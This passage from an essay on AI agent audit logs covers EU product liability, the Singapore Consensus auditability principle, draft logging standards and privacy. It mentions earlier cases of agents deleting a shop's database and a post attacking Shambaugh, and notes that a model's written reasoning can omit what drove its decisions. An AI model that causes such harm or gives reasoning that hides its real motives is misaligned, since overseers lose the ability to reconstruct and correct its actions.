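Even if the company discloses everything, the court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if Goran still faces excessive difficulty in proving them, particularly because of technical complexity, and can show that they are likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with evidence that Goran's brother deleted the folder himself.

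The wording "at the defendant's disposal" is a weakness because a company that refuses to hand over its log risks losing the case, but one that routinely deleted the log after 30 days may have nothing to disclose. Goran would then have to rely on the other presumptions. He normally has three years to sue from the day he knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to compensation can last for ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 for some slow-developing injuries. Six months of logs cover only a small part of that time. A company would find it harder to defeat the adverse inference that Yao proposes for missing records in American law by deleting early.

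The directive also excludes most of the harms described in earlier sections. Only natural persons can claim compensation under it, and only for death, injury, property damage and the loss or corruption of data. The table treats each case as if it had taken place in the EU and involved a commercial product that the new rules cover.

| Harm | Within the directive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Goran's photographs | Yes | The data were private |
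| The shop's customer table | No | The shop is a company and used the data professionally |
| The break-in at Hugging Face | No | The victim is a company |
| Farah's canvas boots | No | A bad purchase is not one of the listed types of damage |
| The post attacking Shambaugh | Only if it caused a medically recognised psychological injury | Damage to reputation is not listed |

Yue's mailbox would be harder to classify. The directive covers property unless its owner uses it exclusively for work, but covers data only if they are "not used for professional purposes". Messages used for both work and private purposes therefore seem to be excluded.

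The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which may exclude many personal agents. A company that sold the model inside such an agent could perhaps still be liable for the model. The directive is also aimed at manufacturers and sellers, so a claim against someone who bought an agent without defects and gave it a reckless instruction would fall under national law, with whatever disclosure rules that law provides.

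### The Singapore Consensus and draft standards

Voluntary guidance covers more agents than either law. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on research priorities for AI safety had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles. One of them, auditability, requires that authorised people be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, during a run and afterwards.

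The guidance divides responsibility for agent records between several parties. The agent's developer should record inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and outcomes. The log should also show how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved affected its decisions. Users should be able to see what the agent did on their behalf. Whoever deploys the agent should protect the log from tampering and set up alerts. When several agents work together, the organisation that coordinates them should keep their records consistent, including across companies.

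This would answer many of the questions the shop's investigator could not. The record of rejected plans and influences needs the most caution, because it would probably come from the model's written reasoning, which can omit what drove a decision. The auditability principle also sets no retention period. According to the report, regulators are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions. That conclusion is premature for European law, since Article 12 requires outright only that logging be automatic.

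Technical standards are more specific but incomplete. AIMS requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven specified fields. Zhao points out that these fields include the action an agent requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. A compliant system could therefore have the same gap as Claude Code's default export, which shows that a command ran but not what the command was. AIMS is also an unfinished draft, so it binds only developers who choose to implement it.

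Another IETF draft defines a hash-chained format for agents' audit logs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a rival system, criticises the draft for having no evaluation and no way to disclose selected entries.

In 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a project on the identity and authorisation of software and AI agents, according to Kurtz and Krawiecka. NIST's draft on documentation, AI 300-1, covers datasets and models and leaves complete systems for later. Zhao notes that such documentation would not describe an agent's approval steps or limits, which were central to the disputes over Kiro and the shop's database. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. An agent's log can be evidence that the organisation follows its procedures, but certification to the standard would not show that a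 particular run had a complete log.

### Privacy, secrecy, cost and surveillance at work

The strongest objection to detailed logging is privacy. An agent that manages someone's mailbox will copy private messages into its transcript, including messages from people who never agreed to use the agent. Keeping transcripts longer increases the amount of data that can be stolen and gives companies more time to find other uses for it.

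Several designs keep proof of an action without keeping its content. For example, halo-record replaces the arguments of a tool call with a hash and a redacted summary. An investigator who later obtains the original command can hash it and check that it matches. If nobody kept the command, the hash alone can't reveal it, but an investigator might guess a short command and test the guess against the hash. An intruder could recover a telephone number the same way unless the software had mixed in a secret value before hashing. According to Zorz, the redaction looks for common formats of passwords and personal data, so it will probably miss private facts written in ordinary sentences.

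*Agent Flight Recorder* instead encrypts the content and lets its holder reveal single events. The shop could give the police the entry that records the deletion and keep other customers' details hidden. *aiAuthZ* adds a way to erase the encrypted content once the retention period ends. It keeps each entry's hash and outcome, so the chain still passes its checks. An investigator who arrived later could prove that the agent had made a decision and what the outcome was, but could not read the text that led to it. This is a reasonable compromise for routine records, but it would not suit Goran's lawsuit, which depends on the content.

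Trade secrets are easier to deal with because courts already handle confidential evidence. Logs may contain a company's system prompts or describe weaknesses in its software. Under the directive on defective products, courts must consider confidentiality when deciding what to disclose, and they can restrict how the parties use a secret during and after the case. Confidentiality is therefore a weak argument against keeping transcripts, though a good one against publishing all of them.

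*Agent Flight Recorder* set a target of less than a millisecond of added time per logged event, which would be negligible. Storing and searching the logs takes far more resources, as OpenAI's long review of its past runs suggests. Keeping full logs longer only for risky uses would reduce the burden, but somebody has to identify those uses in advance, and a shop cleaning up its test database might not have considered the task risky.

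Companies may have another reason to keep fewer records: a detailed log can become evidence against them. Wityak described clients that had written down a necessary safeguard but hadn't put it in place, and regulators and insurers then held this against them. She advised recording why they had delayed and what they were doing in the meantime.

An agent's log also records the employee using it. A coding agent's transcript can show when a developer worked, what they didn't understand and how often they corrected the agent. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. It does not give workers a right to refuse, and it won't cover an ordinary coding agent. Restricting full transcripts to investigators, and only after an incident, would remove much of the temptation to use them for performance reviews. The record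 would still have to include the owner's name so that an investigator could find out who was responsible.
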